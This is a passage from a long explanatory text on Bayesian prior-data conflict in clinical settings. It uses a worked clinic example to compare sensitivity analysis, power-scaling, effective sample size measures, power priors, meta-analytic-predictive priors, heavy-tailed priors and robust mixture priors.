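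Suppose the clinic's analyst learns that the clinic treats only people under 50. The 40 past patients of that age give a Beta(20,20) prior, which has a p-value of 0.59 and leads to an estimate of 0.53. The age difference seems to be a good reason to change the prior, because it was relevant before anyone counted the 12 responses. But the old records could also be sorted by sex, severity or hospital, and one of these groups may well have a response rate near 60% by chance. An analyst who searches until some group passes the test has used the data twice, even if the final choice sounds sensible, and no one can tell from the p-value of 0.59 whether that happened.

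Evans and Jang propose that the analyst list progressively weaker priors before seeing the data and, if the original prior fails the test, move down the list until one passes. To measure how much weaker a fallback is, they generate data from the original prior and count how often each prior would conflict with those data. By their formula for normal priors, a fallback that gave the 100 old patients about a third of their full weight would produce half as many conflicts as the original at the 0.05 level.

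If the clinic's list consisted of priors worth 100, 34 and 17 patients, the analyst would stop at the 17-patient prior and estimate the rate at 0.46. The data still determine which prior is used, but only from a short list that a critic could have examined beforehand. The estimate would also change in smaller steps than if the analyst switched straight to the flat prior. But Evans and Jang have no rule for choosing among equally weak fallbacks, so choosing the list is another subjective judgement.

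## Sensitivity analysis of the prior

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst repeats the calculation under several reasonable priors and reports every answer, whereas an analyst who replaces a prior after a failed test still reports only one. If all the answers lead to the same decision, people who disagree about which of those priors to use can still agree on what to do.

### Rerunning the clinic's analysis

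The analyst first states which conclusion matters, because an estimate can change a lot without changing any decision. Suppose a rival treatment has a response rate of 45%, and the clinic will keep its own treatment only if it estimates that treatment's response rate at 45% or more. Before counting the responses, the analyst picks three alternatives to the full Beta(30,70) prior: a flat prior, the records at half weight, and the records counted as 17 patients, as the drift in the childhood cancer trials suggested. The results below are for 12 responses among the 20 patients.

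| Prior | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval | Probability that the rate exceeds 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.59 | 0.38 to 0.78 | 91% |
| Records worth 17 patients | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.62 | 56% |
| Records worth 50 patients | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 14% |
| Records worth 100 patients | 0.35 | 0.27 to 0.44 | 1% |

The clinic would keep the treatment under the flat prior or with the records worth 17 patients, and drop it with the records worth 50 or 100. To find exactly where the decision changes, let the prior have mean μ and count as n₀ patients, and let y be the observed response rate among n new patients. The posterior mean equals a threshold c when

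n₀ = n(y − c)/(c − μ)

For the clinic, this value, which statisticians call a tipping point, is 20 × 0.15/0.15, or 20 patients. The clinic should keep the treatment if each old patient should count less than a fifth as much as a new one.

This gives the analyst and a critic a specific question to debate. A prior worth 20 patients has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so the decision depends on whether response rates typically vary by more or less than that between groups of patients. In the childhood cancer trials they varied by roughly 10 points, which is too close to that threshold to answer the question.

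The tipping point also depends on the conclusion the analyst specified. If the clinic wanted to be 80% sure that its rate exceeds 0.45, it could count the records as no more than about six patients.

The analyst should choose the alternative priors in advance because anyone who knows the tipping point can pick a range that stops just short of it. Giordano (2025), in *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking*, calls it a myth that Bayesian methods are immune to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives the desired result. Turner, Tweed and Duong recommend that investigators in confirmatory trials make clear whether they planned their priors beforehand.

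The FDA asks for sensitivity analyses in its draft guidance, and the *bayprior* software automates them. It reruns the analysis over a grid of values for the prior's settings and draws a "tornado plot" with one bar for each setting. The length of each bar shows how far the posterior mean moves as that setting varies.

Penn demonstrates the software on an invented cancer trial in which 18 of 40 patients (45%) responded. The main prior pools the opinions of two experts and has a mean of 36%. Penn adds an enthusiastic prior with a mean of 45% and a sceptical one centred at 20%. Analysts usually centre a sceptical prior on the response rate that would mean the treatment doesn't work, which was 30% in this trial. Penn's choice of 20% made the test harsher, and the software reported a mild conflict between the sceptical prior and the data. An analyst could have defended either choice.

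### Measuring small changes

Rerunning a complicated model for every alternative can take a lot of time. Local methods instead measure how fast the answer moves when the analyst changes the prior slightly. In the clinic example, a little calculus gives the rate at which the posterior mean changes with the prior's weight:

change in posterior mean per past patient = −6/(n₀ + 20)²

At the full weight of 100, removing one past patient raises the estimate by about 0.0004. At a weight of 20, removing one raises it by nearly 0.004, about nine times as much. The full prior looks more stable than the discounted one because it outweighs the new data so heavily that one patient more or less makes little difference. However, it also distorts the estimate more if the old patients are unlike the new ones.

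The comparison reverses if the analyst changes the prior mean. Raising it by one percentage point raises the estimate by 0.83 points at full weight and by 0.5 points at a weight of 20. A local method can therefore miss a problem if the analyst changes the wrong feature of the prior.

### Power-scaling

In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) developed a local method that changes the prior and the likelihood separately and compares the effects. They note that published Bayesian studies seldom report sensitivity analyses, and suspect a lack of convenient tools is one reason. Their free software, *priorsense*, needs only one fitted model.

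The method raises the prior density to a power α, which flattens the density and weakens the prior if α is below 1, and sharpens the density if α is above 1. The clinic's prior is proportional to θ^29 (1 − θ)^69, so α = 0.5 gives a prior proportional to θ^14.5 (1 − θ)^34.5, which is Beta(15.5, 35.5). Raising the likelihood to the power 2 is equivalent to counting each new patient twice, which would give 24 responders among 40.

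The table shows the clinic's estimate after each change, both for the 12 responses it observed and for the 6 that would have matched the old records.

| Change | Estimate after 12 responses | Estimate after 6 responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.350 | 0.300 |
| Prior raised to the power 0.5 | 0.387 | 0.303 |
| Prior raised to the power 2 | 0.326 | 0.298 |
| Likelihood raised to the power 0.5 | 0.327 | 0.300 |
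| Likelihood raised to the power 2 | 0.386 | 0.300 |

After 12 responses, strengthening the prior lowers the estimate and strengthening the likelihood raises it. On a graph of the estimate against α, the two lines cross in an X, which Kallioinen and colleagues read as a sign of conflict between the prior and the data. After 6 responses, the estimate hardly changes in either case.

*priorsense* changes α by only 1% in each direction. Software usually represents a posterior by thousands of values drawn from it at random, and *priorsense* reuses those draws. To imitate a changed prior, it gives each drawn value θ a weight of p(θ)^(α − 1). If α is below 1, values that are unlikely under the prior gain weight. For a changed likelihood, the weight is p(y | θ)^(α − 1). *priorsense* smooths the largest weights and warns the user when the result is unreliable.

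It then measures the gap between the cumulative curves of the original and reweighted posteriors, using a distance that runs from 0 to 1. Dividing this distance by log₂(1.01) gives a rate of change per doubling of α. Kallioinen and colleagues treat a rate of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a normal posterior, a rate of 0.05 corresponds roughly to a shift of 0.3 standard deviations per doubling. The clinic's estimate shifts by about 0.7 posterior standard deviations per doubling, whichever part the analyst scales.

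If the posterior is sensitive to the likelihood but not to the prior, the data dominate, as most default priors are meant to allow. Sensitivity to both suggests that the prior and the data conflict. If the posterior is sensitive to the prior but much less sensitive to the likelihood, the data are weak compared with the prior. Kallioinen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who expects a rare event to affect about 1 person in 1,000 and observes 100 people without finding a case. The observations agree with the prior but provide very little information about the rate.

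One model predicts men's body fat from 13 easier measurements, including height, weight and wrist size. It first gave every measurement's coefficient the same normal prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates looked reasonable, but the wrist coefficient had a sensitivity of 0.12 to the prior and 0.09 to the likelihood, which indicated a conflict between the two. Wrist size varies far less than abdomen size (a variance of 0.83 against 102.65), so a realistic wrist coefficient can be much larger, and the shared prior was unintentionally strong for it. Rescaling the priors moved the estimate from −1.45 to −1.86 and removed its sensitivity to the prior.

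A model of Covid-19 deaths is closer to the clinic's problem, because part of its prior came from past research. One prior centred each country's initial reproduction number (the average number of people one case infects) on 3.28, and a second prior controlled how far countries could differ from that figure. Scaling the second prior and scaling the data moved the predicted deaths in Germany on day 50 in opposite directions. Kallioinen and colleagues concluded that the prior needed careful justification.

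Power-scaling can make a severe conflict between prior and data look like weak data. In a simulation with an increasingly misplaced prior, sensitivity to the likelihood fell once the prior began to dominate. The same would happen if a clinic used a Beta(3000,7000) prior. Doubling its data would move the estimate only from 0.3006 to 0.3012, about an eighth of a posterior standard deviation, so power-scaling would indicate weak data. Box's test would still detect the conflict, with a p-value of about 0.006 for 12 responses, which is a good reason to run both checks.

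The method also can't detect a false hard limit, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. It doesn't change a flat prior either. It can also miss larger effects of the prior. In a study of 50 children with ear infections, the treatment estimates passed the test under an unreasonable prior for how much the children varied, even though they differed from the estimates under more reasonable priors. The test did flag the estimate of how much the children varied.

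Kallioinen and colleagues caution against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear. They changed the body fat priors because these were unintentionally strong, but say the change might have been wrong if someone had chosen the priors from real knowledge. The clinic's analyst chose the old records deliberately, so a warning is a reason to examine the records more closely before changing the prior.

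### Counting what a prior is worth

To discount a prior sensibly, an analyst needs to know its effective sample size, but methods for calculating it give different answers for priors outside the simple families. Neuenschwander and colleagues compare the methods on normal data with a variance of 100 per observation and a Student-t prior, which resembles a normal curve but has heavier tails. With three degrees of freedom (which control how heavy the tails are), the same prior is equivalent to 33, 67 or 133 observations, depending on the method.

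The variance method used earlier for the clinic's prior gives the lowest figure, because heavy tails inflate a prior's variance. The highest comes from a method by Morita, Thall and Müller, which divides the curvature of the log prior density at the prior mean by the information in one observation. A t prior's log density curves sharply at the mean, and this method ignores the uncertainty in the tails. Neuenschwander and colleagues average the ratio over the whole prior, which gives 67.

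The methods disagree even more about a prior that gives equal weight to two normal curves centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 2. Each curve alone is worth 25 observations. Together they are worth 12.5 by the variance method, 13.7 by the averaging method and none by Morita's, because the combined density is flat at its mean. For other mixtures, Morita's method can give too high a figure, and *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) describes its results for mixture priors as relatively liberal.

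The disagreement between methods for calculating effective sample size depends on the family of priors. *What is your Prior Worth* (2026) compared five methods for models of networks of related variables. Three, including Morita's, exactly met Neuenschwander and colleagues' consistency requirement, which only the averaging method had met in the earlier comparison. A report that gives an effective sample size should therefore name the method, especially if the prior isn't standard.

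All these methods count the prior's information as a gain even if it is wrong. Wang, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability*, allow a prior's effective sample size to be negative. They calculate how many observations a hypothesis test using only the data would need to give results as strong, on average, as the Bayesian analysis. In a simulation where the true mean was 0, they tried three equally narrow priors, each nominally worth 20 observations. The prior centred at 0 was worth 17, the one at 0.1 was worth 13, and the one at 0.5 was worth −79.

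The formula gives a prior negative value when the prior mean is more than one prior standard deviation from the truth. Judged by mean squared error, however, a prior can still improve the estimate at √2 prior standard deviations or more. Whether a prior helps therefore depends partly on what the analyst wants from it. Both calculations require the true value, which is known in a simulation but not in a real trial. In a trial, the analyst can only calculate how much the prior would help under several assumed true values, which is another form of sensitivity analysis.

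### Turning the prior into data

*Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them* (Oke, 2026) responds to the FDA's support for Bayesian trials with safety recommendations, illustrated with a textbook clinical trial. It recommends that every report include a reference analysis without the informative prior, so that readers can see what the prior adds. It also advises analysts to justify their priors from published research rather than one expert's opinion or philosophical arguments, to translate the prior into data, and to examine the source of those data as critically as they would the study itself.

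The clinic's discounted prior is equivalent to about 5 responders among 17 patients, so a critic can ask where those patients were treated and who judged that they had responded. The full prior is equivalent to 30 responders among 100. Its variance is about a sixth of the variance of the clinic's own response rate, and it predicts 6 responses in 20, half the number observed. Oke recommends using this kind of variance ratio and the prior's predictions of the data as a simple comparison.

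Translating a prior into an equivalent amount of data is more revealing when the prior concerns a treatment's effect. Suppose a cardiologist is 95% sure that a drug neither halves nor doubles the odds of a heart attack, and thinks no effect is the most likely result. This corresponds to a normal prior on the log odds ratio with a variance of about 0.125. In a large trial where heart attacks are rare and equally common in both groups, the estimated log odds ratio has a variance of about 2/A, where A is the number of heart attacks in each group. The prior therefore carries as much information as a trial with 16 heart attacks in each group. If 1% of patients have a heart attack, that trial would need 3,200 people. The cardiologist might be comfortable stating the prior but hesitate to claim that much evidence.

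Oke also argues that Bayesian analyses should supplement conventional ones, not replace them. Turner and colleagues similarly want investigators in confirmatory trials to consider conventional alternatives. The reference analysis also has weaknesses. *What's wrong with Bayes* (2019) gives the example of an estimate one standard error above zero, which could easily be noise. With a flat prior, the probability that the true effect is positive is 84%, or odds of 5 to 1. In *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, Gelman and Yao (2020) also warn that flat or weak priors can lead to terrible inferences. The clinic's 91% in the first row of its table is based on 20 patients and a prior under which a response rate above 90% is as likely as one between 30% and 40%.

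Published research can also mislead. Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, searched titles and abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found "significance" mentioned 18 times as often as "non-significance". This is consistent with researchers mostly reporting statistically significant results, and a prior based on such reports could exaggerate a treatment's effect. Oke's advice still helps, because a reader can check a list of sources for missing or biased studies but can't do the same with an expert's overall impression.

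### Why a stable answer can be wrong

The result of a sensitivity analysis depends on which priors the analyst considers reasonable. If the clinic's analyst tried only priors worth between 80 and 120 patients, the estimate would stay between 0.34 and 0.36, and the analyst could call the conclusion robust. All the priors in the clinic's table except the flat one have a mean of 0.30. An analyst who instead based the prior on the 40 past patients under 50, half of whom responded, would get an estimate above 0.50 however much the prior was discounted, and the clinic would keep the treatment.

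*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) reports that in the ART trial, the probability that the treatment did harm stayed above 93.6% under every prior tried, including one that assumed a benefit. When a conclusion holds from sceptical to enthusiastic priors, the guide attributes it to the data rather than the prior. That is fair, but the data may be misleading. Suppose the clinic records responses in 300 of 500 patients. The estimate is 0.60 with a flat prior and 0.55 with the full records as the prior, so the clinic would keep the treatment under either. If the 60% comes from the recording error in the earlier example, the true rate is 30% and both estimates are far too high.

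When the answer does change, the analyst still has to decide which prior to believe. With the clinic's 20 patients, the posterior mean ranges from 0.35 to 0.59 depending on the prior, and the table doesn't show which row is right. Outside evidence about drift could narrow the choice, as could asking why the old patients responded less often. The analyst could also average the answers, but would have to choose the weights. Kallioinen and colleagues considered a similar idea, giving α its own prior and letting the data help determine α. They preferred to compare separate values of α, partly because an analyst who gave α a prior would have to test the sensitivity to that prior as well.

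## Priors that give way when the new case disagrees

Before seeing the new data, an analyst who doubts the old records can choose a prior that is weak from the start or one that loses influence automatically when the new data contradict it. The main options are to count each past case as a fraction of a new one, to use a prior whose density falls slowly far from its centre, or to mix an informative prior with a vague one.

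### Counting each past patient as a fraction

In earlier examples, the analyst sometimes counted the clinic's 100 old patients as 20 or 17. This is a power prior, which the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the past data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

prior ∝ (likelihood of past data)^a₀ × initial prior

The initial prior describes what the analyst believed before seeing any records. At a₀ = 0 the records have no effect, and at a₀ = 1 they count in full. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* points out that values above 1 rarely make sense, because they would give an old patient more weight than a new one.

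*A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* gives a simple formula for the prior on a response rate. If x past patients responded and z did not, an initial Beta(c,d) prior becomes Beta(a₀x + c, a₀z + d). With a₀ = 0.2 and no initial information, the clinic's records give the earlier Beta(6,14) prior, and an estimate of 0.45 after 12 responses. A flat initial prior would also give 0.45.

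If the old patients turn out to be like the new ones, the discount makes the estimate less precise than it could have been. Had 6 of the 20 responded, the posterior standard deviation would have been 0.072 with the discount and 0.042 without it. The clinic would have to treat another 80 patients to make up the difference.

A fixed discount also stays the same however badly the old records fit the new data. At a₀ = 0.2, the old and new patients have equal weight, so the estimate is always halfway between 30% and the observed rate. If all 20 new patients responded, the estimate would be 65%. The posterior standard deviation is 0.078 after 12 responses, only slightly higher than after 6, which would match the old rate.

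According to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, the main criticism of power priors is that the exponent a₀ is hard to choose. An expert may have a view on how much response rates differ between hospitals, but few people know what power a likelihood should be raised to.

### Estimating the discount from earlier studies

A hierarchical model, like the one used for the secukinumab trial, makes that choice easier to discuss. It treats the true means of different studies as draws from a common distribution with variance v. Shen, Psioda and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, set out the link for normal data. With n₀ past patients from one study, a variance of σ² between patients and no prior information about the common mean, the two methods give the same posterior if

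a₀ = 1/(1 + 2v × n₀/σ²)

The factor of 2 appears because the old and new studies can both differ from the common mean. For the clinic, σ² is about 0.21, so a discount of 0.2 implies that studies vary around their common mean with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. The difference between any two studies has a standard deviation of about 9 points. The roughly 10 points of drift in the childhood cancer trials would give a₀ = 0.17, so the analyst counted the old patients as 17.

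The formula also limits how much a large archive can contribute. The records count as a₀n₀ patients, which can never exceed σ²/2v, or 25 with the 9-point difference. The clinic's 100 records count as 20 patients, and 10,000 records from the same source would count as just under 25, because more patients from one study don't show how studies differ.

If there are several past studies, the analyst can estimate how much they vary. In *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014) do this with a meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior. The analyst fits a hierarchical model to the past studies and uses its prediction of the true rate in a new study as the prior. The prior is narrow if the past studies agree closely and wide if they differ.

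According to *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools*, the secukinumab trial used a MAP prior of Beta(11,32), based on 127 responders among 513 earlier placebo patients. Each earlier patient therefore counted about a twelfth as much as a new one. One of the six new placebo patients responded, so the estimated placebo rate was 12/49, or 24%.

Schmidli and colleagues also show that, if the studies are exchangeable, the analyst would get the same answer by analysing the old and new data together in one model. The new study then helps estimate how much studies vary. If it differs sharply from the others, the estimated variation rises and the old studies have less influence.

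A few studies give a poor estimate of the variation between studies. If each study is so large that chance differences within it hardly matter, and the true rates are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between studies runs from 0.66 to 2.0 times the observed value with eight studies, and from 0.52 to 6.3 times with three. The worth of the past data depends on the square of that standard deviation, so its highest plausible value is about 9 times its lowest with eight studies and about 146 times with three. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors* states that with fewer than five trials, the analyst's own prior for the variation between studies has a crucial effect.

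The clinic has only one set of records, so its analyst can't use them to estimate how much results vary between studies. The analyst has to take that estimate from somewhere else, such as the childhood cancer trials, and then judge whether response rates to this treatment vary as much as survival does in childhood cancer.

Some analysts treat a₀ as unknown and estimate it partly from the new data, but a single comparison provides little information about it. Even if 6 of the clinic's 20 patients had responded, that result would be only about 3.7 times as probable with the records at full weight as with no records. Shen and colleagues review results showing that, as the samples grow, the posterior for a₀ concentrates at zero if the old and new populations differ at all, but never concentrates entirely at one if they are identical.

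### Why heavy tails weaken a distant prior

A prior can also respond to conflict through its shape. The pull of a prior is the distance between the posterior mean and the observed value. If the observed value has a normal error with variance s², integration by parts shows that

pull = s² × average slope of the log prior density

where the average is over the posterior.

The slope depends on the distance u from the prior mean. For a normal prior with standard deviation t, the slope is u/t², which increases steadily, so the pull has no limit. For the heavier-tailed Student-t prior, with ν degrees of freedom and scale t, the slope is

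(ν + 1)u / (νt² + u²)

This rises to a peak at u = t√ν and then falls roughly as (ν + 1)/u, so a very distant prior has almost no pull. A double exponential prior, two exponential curves placed back to back, has the same slope at every distance, so its pull levels off.

The table compares the three priors with s = 1 and t = 0.5, the values in the earlier worked example. The Student-t prior has four degrees of freedom, and the double exponential prior has the same quartiles as the normal prior.

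| Distance of the observed value from the prior mean | Pull of the normal prior | Pull of the double exponential prior | Pull of the Student-t prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

At a distance of 2, the heavy tails make little difference. The same is true for the clinic, where the observed rate of 0.60 is 2.7 standard errors from the prior mean. In the normal approximation, replacing the normal prior with a Student-t prior of the same centre and scale raises the estimate only from 0.34 to 0.39. If 48 of 80 patients had responded, the same rate would be 5.5 standard errors from the prior mean, and the change of prior would raise the estimate more, from 0.42 to about 0.55.

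*Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* traces the idea to de Finetti in 1961 and its formal theory to Philip Dawid, Bruce Hill and Anthony O'Hagan in the 1970s. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, credit Dawid and O'Hagan with conditions under which the posterior rejects one source of information in favour of another. Broadly, the source with the heavier tails gives way, so by choosing the tails the analyst decides in advance which source to discount if the two disagree. An extreme observation overrides the prior when the prior is heavy-tailed and the errors are normal. If instead the prior is normal and the errors are heavy-tailed, the analysis treats the observation as an outlier and stays close to the prior.

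In a regression where the amount of noise is unknown, a Student-t prior that conflicts with the data still affects the uncertainty of every coefficient, even when the conflict is extreme. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* studies a prior that matches the normal curve exactly over its central 95%, for example, and then falls more slowly than any Student-t curve. The influence of this prior shrinks to zero as its centre moves further from the data.

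Neither prior helps if the analyst sets the scale far too small. If the clinic's Student-t prior were ten times narrower, the estimate after 12 responses would be about 0.30, because the tails would contain too little probability to affect it. The same work proposes a curve with completely flat tails for this case.

### Limiting how far the prior can move an estimate

Efron and Morris, whose baseball predictions pulled Roberto Clemente's average too far towards the group mean, also devised a more direct remedy. Their limited-translation estimator moves each estimate towards the mean as usual, but never by more than a fixed amount. With a limit of one standard error, the prediction for Clemente would have been .328 instead of .290, much closer to his eventual .346. The prediction for Thurman Munson, whose bad start was mostly bad luck, would have been slightly worse, at .238 instead of .244,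 against his eventual .316.

Pericchi and Perez show that a double exponential prior has essentially the same effect as the limit. A Bayesian can therefore justify the limit, which might otherwise seem arbitrary, as a belief that exceptional players are more common than a normal curve implies. In the baseball data, however, a double exponential prior with the same quartiles as the normal one would limit how far an estimate moves to about two standard errors, and Clemente's had moved by only 1.6 standard errors. The prediction for him would rise to just .304. The heavy-tailed models' 80% prediction intervals did contain his final average.

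Pericchi and Perez also show that an analyst can keep the normal prior and still get the estimates of a heavy-tailed one by counting squared errors more heavily for players far from the group mean. With suitable weights, the best estimate is exactly the posterior mean under a Cauchy prior (a Student-t prior with one degree of freedom). So an analyst who thinks exceptional cases are rare but especially important can end up with the same estimates as one who thinks they are common.

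### Mixing an informative prior with a vague one

A mixture prior explicitly represents doubt about the old records. In *An insurance policy against unexpected data*, Molenaar (1980) guessed the share of women among students at the University of Groningen. After a computer program questioned him carefully, he settled on a Beta(20,40) prior, which has a mean of one third. He then imagined drawing 100 students and finding only 10 women.

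Bayes' rule would give an estimate of 19% and a 71% probability that a second sample of 100 would contain between 15 and 25 women. Molenaar found this hard to believe. He expected the second sample to contain either about 10 women, because his prior was wrong, or just over 30, because the first sample was a fluke. He also began to remember reasons to doubt his prior; for example, he mostly knew social science students.

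He solved this by giving the original prior a weight of 0.80 and a much vaguer one, Beta(2,2), a weight of 0.20. When a sample of 100 people includes 10 women, the weight on the original prior falls to about 0.09 and the estimate falls to 12%.

The weights change by Bayes' rule. If the informative prior starts with weight w, and the two priors give the observed data probabilities p₁ and p₀, then

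new weight = w × p₁ / (w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₀)

Suppose the clinic's analyst gives Beta(30,70) a weight of 0.8 and a flat prior a weight of 0.2. The informative prior gives 12 responses out of 20 a probability of 0.0068. The flat prior gives every count from 0 to 20 a probability of 1/21, or 0.0476. The weight on the informative prior therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.0054/(0.0054 + 0.0095), or 0.36. The posterior is 0.36 of Beta(42,78) plus 0.64 of Beta(13,9), and its mean is 0.36 × 0.35 + 0.64 × 0.59, or 0.50. The table compares this mixture with the fixed discount and the flat prior.

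| Responders among 20 | Weight on the records | Mixture estimate | Estimate with a₀ = 0.2 | Estimate with a flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

When the data match the records, the mixture keeps most of their benefit. Its posterior standard deviation after 6 responses is 0.047, close to the 0.042 from the full records. After 15 responses, the records have almost no effect on the posterior.

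The mixture also makes the disagreement visible in the posterior, which a single beta prior doesn't. After 12 responses the posterior standard deviation is 0.144, three times as large as after 6 and larger than the 0.10 from the flat prior alone. The 95% credible interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.77. The interval is wide because the analyst now has two competing explanations: either the old patients are relevant and the clinic was lucky, or the clinic is different.

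These explanations give the posterior two peaks, near 0.35 and 0.60, and the mean of 0.50 falls between them. In *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2025) measure the separation by dividing the height of the lower peak by the height of the valley between the peaks. They suggest that a ratio above 2 may indicate strongly separated peaks, and the clinic's ratio is almost exactly 2. Reporting only the mean would hide the two peaks, so the analyst should show the whole posterior curve.

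Molenaar called the small loss of accuracy when the original prior is right an insurance premium. This loss was typically below 10% of the expected squared error when the prior counted for no more observations than the new sample, but he warned that it rises when a strong prior is combined with few data. The clinic's records count for five times as many patients as the new sample, and the loss is about 44%. Even so, if the records are relevant, the expected squared error with the mixture is less than a third of the error with a flat prior.

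Schmidli and colleagues add a vague component to a MAP prior in the same way. MAP priors often have heavy tails already, because the variation between studies is uncertain, but the extra component makes them react faster to a conflict with new data. Holzhauer and Weber, in *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, call the result the de facto standard.

*Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) explains that the variation between past studies determines the width of the informative part of a robust MAP prior, while the mixture weight reflects the suspicion that the new study may not belong with them at all. An analyst could instead mix a vague prior with a power prior, but *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) argues that this allows only two degrees of similarity, none and one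 fixed amount. A robust MAP prior also covers the whole range between them.

### The problem of moderate conflict

Mixture priors give little protection when the new case differs only moderately from the old ones. If 9 of the clinic's 20 patients respond, the observed rate is 45%, 1.5 times the rate in the records. Yet the weight on the records rises from 0.80 to 0.85, because 9 responses have a probability of 0.070 under the informative prior and 0.048 under the flat prior. The estimate is 0.34, only two percentage points higher than with the informative prior alone.

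For that result, the fixed discount does better if the clinic really is different. The mixture moves the estimate further from the records than the fixed discount does only when there are about 11 or more responses. It protects the clinic best when the clinic differs greatly from the records, which the analyst would probably notice anyway.

*Optimal Biological Dose Combination Finding* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated cancer trials that borrow information from another type of cancer. With modest disagreement, a fixed power prior and a mixture prior performed about equally well on average. The paper recommends the mixture because it limits how far the borrowed information can dominate, whatever the new data are. That is a good reason to prefer it when a large error would be very harmful, but a less persuasive one for a clinic that expects a drift of about 10 points.

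One alternative is to model the size of the difference between old and new studies instead of treating the old ones as either fully relevant or irrelevant. Holzhauer and Weber describe a hierarchical model with an extra term for a systematic shift between the two. The shift has a double exponential prior with a sharp peak at zero, so small differences lead to nearly full borrowing, while the tails allow large ones. They report that this model handles moderate conflict better than a robust MAP prior and also performs well when conflict is very small or very large.

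They applied it to heart attacks and similar events in 54 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, using control groups from 64 other trials as past data. The older control patients had 0.009 events per patient-year and the newer ones 0.013. A hierarchical model without the shift term relied more heavily on the low older rate, which made rosiglitazone look more harmful. With the shift term, the estimate was close to the estimate made without the older trials. The differences were small because the rosiglitazone trials had 18,000 patients of their own. The estimate from a small trial would have depended much more on the choice of model.

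### How wide the vague part should be

Making the vague part of a mixture as wide as possible, to keep it from adding information, can restore the influence of the records. Each part's weight depends on how well it predicted the data, and a very wide prior spreads its probability over so many possible results that it gives each one a low probability.

Suppose the clinic replaces the flat prior with Beta(0.01,0.01), which counts as a fiftieth of a patient. This prior puts nearly all its probability on rates very close to 0 or 1, so it gives 12 responses in 20 a probability of about 0.001. The informative prior gives that result a higher probability, 0.0068, so its weight rises from 0.80 to 0.96 and the estimate falls to 0.36. By trying to make the vague part more neutral, the analyst has almost removed the protection it provided.

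Statisticians call this effect Lindley's paradox. With normal priors, doubling the width of an already very wide vague part roughly halves the probability density it gives the data, which roughly doubles the odds in favour of the records. As the width grows without limit, the weight on the records approaches 1, however badly they conflict with the data.

As a precaution, analysts usually give the vague part of the prior as much information as one patient. But if that part is a normal curve, its pull on the estimate still grows without limit as the conflict grows. With 20 new patients, it moves the estimate 1/21 of the way back to the curve's centre, and that distance matters if the conflict is extreme. Weru and colleagues found that analysts can limit the resulting errors by using a Student-t curve for the vague part or by centring that part on the mean of the new data. The second option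 uses the data twice and more often produces two peaks.

*On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2025) shows that a very wide vague part is safe if the analyst also lowers the starting weight on the records. In the limit of a very wide vague part, how the weight responds to the data depends on the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the widths of the two parts' predictions. An analyst who makes the vague part's predictions ten times as wide should therefore divide the starting odds by ten.

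In one example, the past data are worth 100 patients and the new control group has 50. Giving the past data a starting weight of 0.50, with a vague part worth one patient, leads to practically the same updated weights as giving them 0.11, with a vague part worth a sixty-fourth of a patient. The advantage of the second, wider vague part is that it hardly matters where the analyst centres it.

### Choosing the starting weight

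The choice of weight can decide what the clinic does. After 12 responses, the estimate is 0.56 if the analyst starts with a weight of 0.5 on the records, 0.50 with 0.8, and 0.42 with 0.95. If the clinic keeps its treatment only when the estimate is at least 0.45, an analyst who started with 0.95 would drop it. An analyst who puts a probability distribution on the weight still has to make this choice. Weru and colleagues cite a proof that the result is the same as using the distribution's average as a fixed weight.

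A natural way to set the weights is to ask experts how likely the past data are to be relevant, but a weight means little unless the analyst also states the width of the vague part. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* interprets a weight of 0.2 on the vague part as a 20% chance of conflict. Ratta and colleagues' example, however, shows that weights of 0.50 and 0.11 can produce the same analysis.

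Ratta and colleagues suggest instead asking clinicians what result would leave them evenly divided on whether the past patients were relevant. The analyst then calculates the starting weight from their answer. If the clinic's doctors answered "10 out of 20", and the vague part remained flat, the starting weight would be 0.56. After 12 responses it would fall to 0.15, and the estimate would be 0.55. Doctors can probably answer this question more reliably than one about an abstract weight, though they should answer it before seeing the data.

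The updated weight is also easy to misread. *Qualify-Then-Borrow* (2026), which uses the same kind of mixture as the clinic, cautions that the weight is not the proportion of past patients borrowed. The clinic's weight of 0.36 after 12 responses doesn't mean that 36 past patients were added to the analysis, and the posterior is less certain than it would be without the past patients.

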